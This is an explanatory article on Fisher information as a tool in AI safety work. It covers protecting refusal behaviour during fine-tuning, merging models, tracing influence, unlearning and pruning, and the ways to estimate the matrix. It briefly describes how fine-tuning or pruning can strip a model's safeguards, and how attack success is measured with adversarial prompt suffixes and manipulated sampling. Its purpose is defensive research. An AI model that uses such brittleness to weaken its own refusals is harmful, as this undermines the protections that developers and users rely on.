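# Fisher information as a tool for preserving, merging, tracing, unlearning and pruning in AI safety

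## What Fisher information measures and how safety work uses it

Fisher information measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its parameters change slightly. Ronald Fisher introduced it to statistics in 1922 to express how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Machine-learning researchers began using it in the 1990s to speed up training, and later to judge which parts of a neural network matter for something the network can already do. AI safety researchers are mostly interested in this later use. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on harmless material can partly undo this, as can merging the model with others or shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware. If Fisher information identifies the parameters that refusals depend on, engineers can protect those parameters. Researchers also use it to trace a behaviour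 back to training examples and to remove unwanted knowledge from a model.

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, p(y|x). Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, because it turns a long product into a sum. The gradient of the log-probability lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps along such gradients to make the responses in the training data more probable.

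Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Updating every parameter takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to each chosen one. With either method, the model may lose earlier abilities. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, attribute this abrupt loss, called catastrophic forgetting, to new training that changes weights the old task needed. When Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on mathematics problems, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 65.8, but its average on three commonsense reasoning tests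 fell from 59.1 to 43.8. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite cases in which fine-tuning on mathematics or code, with nothing harmful in the data, weakened a model's safeguards.

### The definition and the local rule

The Fisher information of a model with parameters θ is a matrix:

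F(θ) = E[g gᵀ], where g = ∇ log p(y|x).

Computing the Fisher information matrix F starts with sampling a response to a prompt from the model and finding the gradient g of that response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The outer product g gᵀ is a matrix of the products of every pair of entries in g, and F is the average of this matrix over prompts and responses. Entry i on the diagonal is the average squared gradient for parameter i. An off-diagonal entry measures how much the effects of two parameters on the log-probability vary together. With n parameters, F has n² entries, so work on large models has to use approximations, which introduce errors.

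In this definition, the model generates the responses, but the researcher chooses the source of the prompts, and F changes with that choice. For example, a model has one Fisher matrix on algebra problems and another on requests for help with a fraud. Springer and colleagues therefore define a separate matrix for each "alignment skill", such as refusal or medical accuracy.

An average of squared gradients measures sensitivity because of its link to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is zero only when the distributions agree. For a small step d in the parameters,

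KL(θ ‖ θ + d) ≈ ½ dᵀFd.

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives this line by line with a Taylor expansion of the KL divergence around d = 0, where the divergence is zero because the two distributions are the same. The slope there is also zero. It equals minus the average of g under the model's own probabilities, and since p times ∇ log p is ∇p, that average is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The first nonzero term is therefore the quadratic one, whose matrix is −E[∇² log p]. Since ∇² log p equals ∇²p/p − g gᵀ, and the average of ∇²p/p is zero because it is the second derivative of the total probability, this matrix equals E[g gᵀ], which is F. Pang and colleagues note that the derivation requires the probabilities to be smooth in the parameters and the set of possible outputs to stay the same after the step.

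A model with a single parameter t makes the rule concrete. Let it answer "yes" with probability p = sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and "no" otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for a "yes" and −p for a "no", so the average square is

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At t = 0, p is 0.5 and F is 0.25. For a step of 0.2, the rule gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005, and the exact KL divergence is 0.00499. For a step of 2, the rule gives 0.5, but the exact value is about 0.43, so the approximation becomes less accurate as the step grows.

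Fisher information also depends on the starting point. At p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01, and a step of 0.2 produces a KL divergence of roughly 0.0002. If the model is already sure of an answer, a parameter that determines that answer can have a low Fisher value, even though a large enough change to the parameter would reverse the answer. This complicates safety work because a well-trained model refuses blatantly harmful requests with near certainty.

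Adding another parameter shows why F is a matrix. Let t = a + b, again at p = 0.5, so that all four entries of F are 0.25. Raising both a and b by 0.2 gives a predicted KL divergence of 0.02. Raising a by 0.2 and lowering b by 0.2 leaves the output unchanged, and dᵀFd is zero. Sensitivity therefore depends on the direction of the combined change in parameter space as well as on the individual parameters. The eigenvectors of F give a natural set of directions, and each eigenvalue is the sensitivity along its eigenvector. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) points out that local damage to refusals depends on both the size of the leading eigenvalues and how far fine-tuning moves the model along their eigenvectors.

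### Curvature of the loss

The Fisher matrix is closely related to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) explains that when the loss is the negative log-probability, both matrices average its second derivatives, the Hessian over outputs from the dataset and the Fisher matrix over outputs from the model.

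The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix is also closely related to the Fisher matrix. The Hessian is the sum of two terms, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's raw outputs, and the other from the curvature of the network itself, multiplied by the prediction errors. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term. For squared error, and for the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, the curvature of the loss does not depend on the label, so the Gauss–Newton and Fisher matrices are identical. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, also bound the gap between the Gauss–Newton matrix and the Hessian by the size of the prediction errors. If the model fits the data perfectly, all three matrices are equal.

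When the model doesn't fit the data perfectly, the Fisher information and the second derivative of the loss can differ a good deal. Suppose the probability of "yes" is sigmoid(w²), the correct answer is "yes", and w is 0. The Fisher information is then zero, while the second derivative of the loss is −1, because moving w in either direction makes the correct answer more likely. The Fisher matrix never has negative curvature, which makes it convenient for building penalties and Gaussians. But it measures only the size of a change in outputs, so a step that makes refusals firmer can have the same KL divergence as one that weakens them.

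Turning a statement about outputs into one about safety requires a further assumption. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model already gives ideal responses with exactly the right probabilities. Any change in those probabilities then makes the model less aligned, and the loss of alignment equals the average KL divergence on the safety prompts, which is about ½ dᵀFd. They describe the assumption as idealised and argue that weaker local conditions would be enough. But if the model is not at an optimum on the safety data, the safety loss has a slope at the starting point as well as a curvature. For a small step, that slope can raise or lower the loss, and its effect can outweigh the quadratic term.

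### The Laplace approximation and what each task does with F

Several safety methods interpret this curvature probabilistically. Bayesian statistics treats parameters as uncertain and describes them with a posterior distribution, the probability of each parameter setting given the data. Nobody can compute this distribution for a large network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. It takes the trained parameters as the peak and expands the log of the posterior to second order around them. The Gaussian's precision, the inverse of its variance, is the curvature at the peak, and researchers substitute the Fisher matrix for this curvature. High Fisher information therefore means that the data determine the parameter precisely. In the one-parameter model, 100 independent answers split evenly between "yes" and "no" give a total Fisher information of 25. With no prior preference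 among values of t, the variance is 1/25 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, uses the Gaussian from the old task as the prior for the new one. Taking the logarithm of this Gaussian gives a fine-tuning penalty on each parameter's squared distance from its old value, weighted by its Fisher information. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (Matena and Raffel, 2021) applies the same Gaussians to merging, which combines several models into one by averaging their parameters. The method finds the parameters with the highest joint probability under all the models' Gaussians, which is an average weighted by Fisher information. If a parameter is 1 with Fisher information 3 in one model, and 3 with Fisher information 1 in another, the merged value is 1.5, whereas a plain average would give 2.

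Other tasks use the matrix differently. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight, which requires the inverse of the curvature. Unlearning aims to remove the effect of some data, the forget set, while keeping performance on other data, the retain set. Pruning sets parameters to zero to make a model smaller. The table gives typical forms. All but the one for influence functions use the diagonal Fisher, which keeps one number Fᵢ per parameter. The researcher chooses the constant c.

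| Task | What it does with the Fisher matrix | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Multiplies each parameter's squared movement by it | (c/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − old θᵢ)² |
| Merging | Uses it as the weights of an average | Σ Fᵢθᵢ / Σ Fᵢ, summed over the models |
| Influence functions | Inverts it, after adding a small constant for stability | uᵀ(F + cI)⁻¹v, with u and v the gradients for the behaviour and for the training example |
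| Unlearning | Ranks parameters by it | Fᵢ on the forget set relative to Fᵢ on the retain set |
| Pruning | Ranks parameters by the estimated damage from removing them | ½ θᵢ² Fᵢ |

There is decent evidence that these numbers measure something real about a network. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested the diagonal Fisher in six settings in *Fishers for Free?*, including EWC, two kinds of merging, and pruning. In each setting it beat a baseline that used no Fisher information, such as plain averaging or random pruning. None of the six settings involved safety training.

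A ranking of parameters by Fᵢ alone depends on how each parameter is scaled. If a programmer stores a parameter at a tenth of its value and has the network multiply it by ten, the model behaves exactly as before, but the parameter's Fisher information rises a hundredfold. The EWC penalty, the pruning score and the ratio of forget to retain values stay the same because the factor cancels.

### Sensitivity and specificity

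In most of these studies, "aligned behaviour" means refusing harmful requests, and the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama-2 chat models on 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection. They tested the models under normal use, with adversarial text at the end of the prompt, and with manipulated sampling of the reply, and counted an attack as successful when the reply lacked the key phrases that mark a refusal. This count takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it is crude. It treats gibberish as a successful attack, can treat a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions as a refusal, and gives a perfect score to a model that refuses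 everything. It also doesn't measure honesty or the soundness of medical advice.

Even with a perfect measure of refusal, a parameter's high Fisher value on harmful prompts is evidence of sensitivity, meaning that changing the parameter changes the model's outputs on safety data. It is little evidence of specificity, meaning that the change damages safe behaviour more than general ability. Wei and colleagues explain why with a request for five steps to commit a fraud. To decline it properly, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and compose a suitable reply. Parameters that serve ordinary reading and writing are therefore likely to have high Fisher values on such prompts too. Suppose one parameter has a Fisher value of 4 on both harmful and ordinary prompts, and another has 1 on harmful prompts and 0.01 on ordinary ones. A ranking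 on safety data alone puts the first parameter higher, although the second is far more specific to safety.

The term "safety-critical parameters" has more than one meaning. In the stricter sense, these are parameters whose change damages safe behaviour more than general ability. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a parameter more safety-critical the more an intervention on it affects a safety score. This measures safety more directly than a generic loss does, because the score rates the responses themselves, but the definition includes no comparison with general ability. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) separates the requirements more clearly. Changing a proposed "safety region" should alter safety behaviour (reliability) and leave other abilities alone (locality),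 and different safety datasets should identify the same region. The methods the paper tested, none of them based on Fisher information, largely failed this last requirement.

How much specificity matters depends on the task. A penalty such as EWC can work with sensitivity alone, because holding a shared parameter in place still protects the refusals along with everything else that depends on it, though it leaves the model less free to learn the new task. Unlearning needs more specificity, because weakening a shared parameter also removes abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

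## Estimating the Fisher information of a large model

The full Fisher matrix of a language model with 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and computing even its diagonal exactly would require averaging over every possible response to every prompt. Researchers therefore estimate the matrix. Their estimate depends on which data they use, where the responses come from, how they combine the gradients, which part of the matrix they keep, and which checkpoint (saved version of the model) they measure. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) notes that papers using EWC rarely explain how they computed the Fisher information, and that code available online does it in several different ways.

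### Data and labels

According to Li and colleagues, researchers usually average a diagonal estimate over a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The responses in these examples can come from the model or from a dataset, and machine-learning papers call them labels in either case. To estimate the Fisher information for refusals, an engineer needs only a set of harmful requests if the model supplies the responses, but someone must also write or generate the refusals if a dataset supplies them.

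Write gᵢ(x, y) for the derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to parameter i, and N for the number of examples. The exact version of the diagonal computes a gradient for every possible label and weights its square by the model's probability for that label:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵧ p(y|x) gᵢ(x, y)².

The sampled-label version draws one label ŷ from the model for each input. It is correct on average but noisier:

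Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ gᵢ(x, ŷ)².

The empirical Fisher has the same form, with the dataset's label y* in place of the sampled one:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ gᵢ(x, y*)².

The batched version divides the data into M groups B of b examples each, and squares the average gradient of each group:

Fᵢ = (1/M) Σ_B [(1/b) Σₓ gᵢ(x, y*)]², with the inner sum over the examples in B.

The sampled-label and empirical formulas look almost the same but can give very different values. For the yes-or-no model with p = sigmoid(t) and a dataset whose answer is always "yes", the exact value at p = 0.9 is p(1 − p) = 0.09, while the empirical value is (1 − p)² = 0.01. At p = 0.999, the exact value is about 0.001 and the empirical value is 0.000001, about a thousand times smaller. The empirical value can also be too large. If the dataset's answer were "no" at p = 0.9, it would be 0.81, nine times the exact value.

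Kunstner and colleagues gave the general argument against the empirical Fisher in 2019. Its labels don't come from the model, so despite its name it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix. The two matrices approach each other at a minimum of the loss only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has been trained on enough data for its size. Large neural networks rarely meet the second condition. They can fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes every individual gradient, and therefore the empirical Fisher, close to zero even though the loss still has curvature. With squared error, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared prediction error, so an example that the model fits perfectly contributes nothing.

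The empirical Fisher can differ from the true Fisher even when a model is accurate. In one set of small classification problems, Kunstner and colleagues compared a model whose assumptions matched the data with models whose assumptions did not. The mismatched models were more accurate (at least 85%, against 73%), but their empirical Fisher was a poor approximation of the true Fisher even at the minimum of the loss. On one regression problem, training steps computed with the empirical Fisher pointed almost opposite to those computed with the true Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in nearly all cases, and note that sampling one label per example from the model takes no more computation than using the dataset's label.

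Their argument concerns curvature and optimisation. Ranking parameters by importance may tolerate a cruder estimate, and Li and colleagues used the empirical diagonal in all six settings where it beat methods without Fisher information. For safety data, though, the source of the labels could matter in a way these experiments don't cover. If people or another model wrote the refusals in a dataset, the model under study may give their wording a low probability. The gradients would then partly reflect the unfamiliar phrasing, which has little to do with the decision to refuse. This is an inference from the formula, and the studies above didn't measure it.

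### Squaring before averaging

A parameter's Fisher information is the average of its squared per-example gradients. Suppose the gradient is +1 on one example and −1 on another. The mean of the squares is 1, but a batched estimate averages the gradients before squaring, which gives 0. This would make the parameter look irrelevant, although it affects the output on both examples. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the whole dataset is zero for every parameter, so a single batch containing all the data would give a Fisher estimate of zero everywhere.

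van de Ven traces the batched version to PyTorch, a popular software library for training neural networks. Its standard batch operations return only the combined gradient, so squaring individual gradients means processing examples one at a time. Two popular libraries for continual learning (training on a sequence of tasks), Avalanche and PyCIL, square the combined gradients, which probably makes this the most common version in that field.

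Batching also changes the scale of the estimate. If the gradients in a batch of 128 are unrelated and average to zero, the square of their mean is typically about 1/128 of their mean square, so EWC needs a penalty about 128 times stronger to have the same effect. Some implementations square the sum of the gradients instead of the mean, which makes every value larger by a factor of the batch size squared. A penalty strength copied from another paper can therefore be far too large or too small, even when both papers report using "the Fisher".

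Batching does much less harm when the labels are sampled from the model. Suppose two gradients are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Across the four equally likely combinations, the square of their sum is 4, 0, 0 and 4, which averages to 2, the same as the sum of their squares. The cross terms cancel on average because the gradient of the log-probability has a mean of zero under the model's own distribution. Li and colleagues use this result and add that the cross terms do not cancel with dataset labels, so the batched estimate is biased as well as noisy.

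The same reasoning applies within a single response, whose gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the model generated the response, the cross terms between tokens average to zero, and the Fisher matrix is the sum of the token-level matrices. If the response comes from a dataset, the cross terms generally remain, so squaring the token gradients before adding them gives a different result from adding them first.

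To measure how much these choices affect EWC, van de Ven trained image classifiers on five tasks in sequence, with two classes and a separate output layer for each task. Split MNIST, the easier benchmark, uses handwritten digits, and Split CIFAR-10, the harder one, uses small colour photographs. For Split CIFAR-10, van de Ven used a reduced version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, without pretraining. Each result is an average over 30 random seeds, at the penalty strength that worked best for that way of estimating the Fisher information. The table gives accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 over all five tasks at the end of training.

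| Version | Gradients computed | Final accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | One per class for every image | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | One per class for 500 images | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled label | One per image | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | One per image | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched empirical | One per 128 images | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | None | 69.53% | 627 s |

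Every version improved accuracy by about 14 points or more over training without a penalty, and the versions differed by less than two points. The exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77, which is suggestive but not conclusive. On Split MNIST, all versions reached about 99%, against 85.41% without a penalty. However, the best penalty strengths differed by orders of magnitude. An engineer can get good results from any version on tasks like these by tuning the strength for that version, but may conclude that EWC doesn't work after reusing a published value.

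van de Ven's advice is to compute the Fisher exactly and, if computing time is short, to use fewer examples. The 500-example version supports this, since it kept almost all of the accuracy and added only 41 seconds to training. The advice is harder to follow for a language model. Each task in these experiments had two classes, so the exact version needed two gradients per image. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 gradients at every position in the text, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Sampling responses from the model is the closest practical substitute.

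### What the diagonal leaves out

Even an exact diagonal ignores interactions between parameters. Suppose two parameters have the Fisher matrix

F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

The rule KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd gives a KL of about ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9 for the step (1, 1), which raises both parameters by 1. For the step (1, −1), which raises one and lowers the other, it gives about ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The diagonal of F alone gives 1 for both steps. An EWC penalty built on the diagonal is therefore too weak in the first direction, where the outputs change quickly, and ten times too strong in the second, where it discourages changes that would hardly affect the old task.

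The size of this error depends on the coordinates, the numbers used to describe the model. If we replace the parameters a and b with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, the model is the same, but its Fisher matrix now has 1.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the diagonal approximation is exact. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the full matrix, dᵀFd is the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, provided that the step d is converted to the new coordinates too. With the diagonal alone, the EWC penalty stays the same when individual parameters are rescaled, but it changes when new coordinates mix several parameters.

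LoRA, for example, writes a weight update as the product BA of two thin matrices. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the product and therefore the model unchanged. The diagonal Fisher values of the matrix entries generally do change, so an importance ranking of LoRA parameters partly reflects how training happened to divide the product between the two matrices.

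Few researchers can compare the diagonal with the full Fisher matrix, because the full matrix is too big. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* by training an image generator small enough for its whole empirical Fisher matrix to fit in a graphics processor's memory. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. At every noise level, the diagonal had a relative error close to 1.0, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. The error can be this large even when each off-diagonal entry is small, because the diagonal has only n of the n² entries. But the largest eigenvalue was typically 10 to 100 times the others, which means that one direction involving many parameters accounted for most of the sensitivity.

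Wang and colleagues then built an EWC penalty from that single direction and tested it on larger generators that learned image classes in sequence. They scored the images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, a baseline that trained on images generated by the previous model scored 61.2. Adding diagonal EWC worsened the score to 72.6, while adding the single-direction penalty improved it to 50.5. Without the generated images, both penalties performed badly, scoring 128.6 and 120.0 respectively. They report a single penalty weight of 15,000 for all tasks. Different estimators need very different weights, so tuning may explain part of the gap. Their mathematical argument for a single dominant direction relies on heavy image noise, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models.

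### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps some of the interactions between weights while remaining practical to compute. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced it to speed up training. K-FAC uses the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector a by a matrix of weights. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is δᵢaⱼ. Each Fisher entry for the layer is therefore the average of a product of two inputs and two output gradients.

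K-FAC sets all interactions between different layers to zero. Within a layer, it averages the inputs and the output gradients separately:

F_layer = E[(aaᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ)] ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[δδᵀ].

A ⊗ S is the Kronecker product of A and S, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights, the exact Fisher block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S together have 33.6 million. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need to be inverted. According to Martens and Grosse, a K-FAC update takes only several times as much computation as an ordinary gradient step, and the memory and computation needed to store and invert the approximation don't grow with the amount of data.

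Averaging separately causes errors when large inputs and large output gradients occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input a and output gradient δ, and there are two equally common examples. In the first, a and δ are both 2, and in the second, both are 0. The weight's gradient, aδ, is 4 in the first example and 0 in the second, so the true Fisher value, which is the average squared gradient, is 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ². Both averages are 2, so it gives 4. If one example has a = 2 and δ = 0 and the other has a = 0 and δ = 2, the true value is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

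*Eigenvalue-corrected* K-FAC, or EK-FAC, addresses this error. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced the method, which for each layer works as follows:

1. Run the model on the data and compute A and S, as in K-FAC.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and of S. Their Kronecker product Q defines a new set of coordinates for the layer's weights.
3. Express the gradient of each example in these coordinates.
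4. Average the square of each coordinate over the examples. These averages replace the eigenvalues that K-FAC would use, and form a diagonal matrix Λ.
5. Use QΛQᵀ as the estimate of the layer's Fisher block.

In the one-weight example, the fourth step recovers the correct values of 8 and 0. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) explains that the averages in this step are exactly the diagonal of the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates. EK-FAC is therefore a diagonal approximation, but in coordinates that follow the main directions of each layer's inputs and output gradients. It still ignores interactions between layers and any remaining interactions between the new coordinates. For the layer above, it stores 16.8 million averages and 33.6 million eigenvector entries, or about three numbers per weight.

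Multiplying a vector by the inverse means converting the vector to the new coordinates, dividing each coordinate by its average plus a damping constant, and converting back. The damping matters because many averages are close to zero, and dividing by them alone would magnify noise. A closer approximation of the matrix doesn't guarantee a closer approximation of its inverse. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* makes this caveat about training steps, and it applies equally to the inverse in influence functions.

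*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) tests several approximations more directly, by retraining GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on different subsets of a text collection and comparing the outcomes with each approximation's predictions. Among the methods that can handle models with billions of parameters, EK-FAC predicted best, ahead of plain K-FAC. This paper's version of EK-FAC samples labels from the model, whereas the 2018 paper used the empirical Fisher, as Kunstner and colleagues point out, so two results labelled "EK-FAC" may be based on different matrices.

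### Random projection

Another way to handle the size of the matrix is to shorten the gradients first. Multiplying each gradient by the same random k × n matrix R reduces it from n numbers to k. If R is suitably scaled, the inner product of two shortened gradients is close to that of the originals, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The average outer product of the shortened gradients is RFRᵀ, which has only k² entries. With k = 2,048, that is about 4 million, few enough to invert the matrix directly while keeping the interactions.

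Each coordinate of the shortened gradient mixes all the parameters, so random projection suits influence functions, which need inner products between gradients, better than pruning, which needs a score for each weight. Random projection also ignores which directions matter. Heo and colleagues instead keep the EK-FAC directions with the largest averages and find the main directions of variation among them. They then store only the sign of each coordinate, plus one scale per layer. On GPT-2, their method predicted retraining outcomes better with 96 kilobytes per training example than every rival compression method, including those based on random projection, did with 1,536 kilobytes.

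For a model with 32 billion parameters, one uncompressed gradient takes 62.4 gigabytes, and the compressed version takes about 116 kilobytes. Producing the compressed version took a quarter of a second per example on one Nvidia B200 processor, after 18.4 minutes of one-time preparation. Retraining models this large would take too much compute, so for the larger models the compressed scores were checked only for agreement with EK-FAC. This check would not detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

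### Reusing the optimiser's statistics

The cheapest estimate comes from numbers that training has already produced. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, keeps a running average v of squared gradients for each parameter and uses it to adjust the size of each step:

v ← αv + (1 − α)(average gradient of the current batch)².

Li and colleagues tested whether this running average can replace the diagonal Fisher. Unlike the exact diagonal Fisher, the running average uses the dataset's labels, squares gradients after averaging them over the batch, and includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. With the usual α = 0.999, a gradient's weight falls to about a third of its initial value after 1,000 steps.

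In their six settings, the running average performed about as well as the empirical diagonal. It did slightly worse in pruning and better in one kind of merging, though they attribute the better merging result to the instability of that task. Loading the running average took under a second, while computing the empirical diagonal took 21 minutes for EWC, about 8 hours for one of the merging experiments, and over 14 hours for a comparison of 22 language tasks. Because the running average was compared only with the empirical diagonal, the results don't show how close either estimate is to the true Fisher.

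EWC was the only setting sensitive to the overall scale of the Fisher estimate, because the others use only relative values. On Split CIFAR-100, a sequence of ten image tasks, EWC reached 75.96% accuracy with the empirical diagonal and 75.30% with a rescaled running average. Without rescaling, accuracy fell to 61.53%. Shortening the average by setting α to 0.95 gave 72.80%. Merging sometimes suffered when the models hadn't finished training and the average covered too few steps.

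The running average reflects whatever data the optimiser processed last, which limits its use in safety work. An engineer can't get its value for harmful requests alone unless the final stage of training consisted of such requests, so it is better for measuring general sensitivity than for locating the parameters involved in refusals. Developers also rarely release optimiser statistics with their models, which makes the running average more useful to companies that train their own models than to outside researchers.

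### Confident outputs and the choice of checkpoint

Fisher information is calculated at one setting of the parameters, so every estimate depends on the choice of checkpoint. EWC normally estimates it on the finished model, just before fine-tuning starts, and keeps the estimates fixed as fine-tuning changes the parameters. Garg and colleagues recompute the Fisher matrix for the new task on every pass through the data, and after each task they blend it into the matrix for older tasks. An earlier checkpoint would often give larger values because the model was less confident in its answers, but those values would describe that checkpoint rather than the finished model.

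The finished model has a particular problem with answers it has learned well. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analyse the last layer of a classifier, which produces a raw score z for each class before the model converts the scores into probabilities. For the weights of class k, the importance that EWC assigns is the average of

(pₖ − yₖ)² × (∂zₖ/∂wₖ)²,

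where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, the first factor is close to zero for every class. The weights behind a reliable answer then get almost no protection. This formula uses the dataset's labels, so it describes the empirical Fisher. With labels sampled from the model, the first factor averages to pₖ(1 − pₖ), which shrinks more slowly but still becomes small.

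They reverse the sign of every raw score while computing the importance values. With two classes, a probability of 0.999 for the correct class becomes 0.001, and the first factor rises from 0.000001 to about 0.998, so confident correct answers now contribute most. The resulting importance score is not an estimate of Fisher information, because it no longer approximates the KL divergence and the Gaussian interpretation of EWC no longer applies.

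On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reversing the scores raised final accuracy from 5.76% with ordinary EWC to 58.94%. The network learned 50 classes first and the rest in ten steps, without storing old images. In a harder version with 20 equal steps, reversing the scores raised accuracy from 5.28% to 17.17%. Liu and Chang also trained a model on four tasks that combine images and text. Accuracy on the first task fell from about 68% to 18.7% with EWC and to 33.6% with their method, while accuracy on the last task was 59% with both.

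Some of the improvement may have other causes. Reversing the scores makes most importance values much larger, which strengthens the penalty unless the researcher reduces its weight. The image experiments also use PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found the batched estimate, so batching may have weakened the EWC baseline. A comparison with sampled labels and a separately tuned penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from the reversal.

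Aljundi (2019), in *Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, had already noted the underlying difficulty that loss gradients are close to zero at a minimum of the loss. Aljundi's method, Memory Aware Synapses, measures how strongly each parameter affects the size of the network's output vector, without using the loss or the labels. Liu and Chang found it better than ordinary EWC in most of their image tests but worse than their own method. They argue that it protects too much, because a class with a large negative raw score gets high importance even though its probability is practically zero.

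The exact Fisher has this problem too. In the one-parameter model, it is 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. A stronger penalty would make up for this if every example's contribution shrank equally. But the Fisher matrix averages over examples, so one prompt on which the model is undecided can count as much as 250 prompts on which it is nearly certain. The quadratic rule also fails for a step as large as the one from p = 0.999 to p = 0.5, which lowers t by 6.9. The rule gives a KL divergence of 0.024, while the true value is 0.685.

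Fisher estimates therefore probably understate the importance of parameters behind well-trained refusals. Borderline requests would dominate the average, with blatant ones contributing little. Within a refusal, the model may be almost certain of the opening words, which establish that it is refusing, and much less certain of the later wording. The estimate would then mostly measure sensitivity to wording, and a penalty based on it could leave the decision to refuse poorly protected against a large change. This is an inference, because van de Ven, Liu and Chang, and Aljundi did not test refusals. It may also overstate the problem, because parameters that produce refusals probably affect many less certain outputs too, which would keep those parameters' Fisher values high.

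## Penalising changes to important parameters during fine-tuning

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC; Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) is the most direct use of Fisher information estimates. During fine-tuning, it more heavily penalises changes to parameters with higher Fisher information on the old task. In safety work, the old task is usually refusing harmful requests, and the new task is whatever a customer wants the model to learn. EWC suits companies that fine-tune their own models on data customers upload, because these companies control the training procedure but not the data.

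### Deriving the penalty

A developer who wants a model to learn mathematics and keep refusing harmful requests could train it on mathematics problems and safety data together. EWC replaces the safety data with a summary of what they imply about the parameters. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | old and new data) = log p(new data | θ) + log p(θ | old data) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the total loss on the new data. For the second, EWC substitutes the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation, with the inverse of the diagonal Fisher as its variance, as *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates* (2023) describes. If Fᵢ is an average per example, the precision is Fᵢ times the number of old examples. Dividing everything by the number of new examples, because training normally minimises an average loss, gives the quantity to minimise:

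average new loss + (c/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − old θᵢ)², with c = (number of old examples) / (number of new examples).

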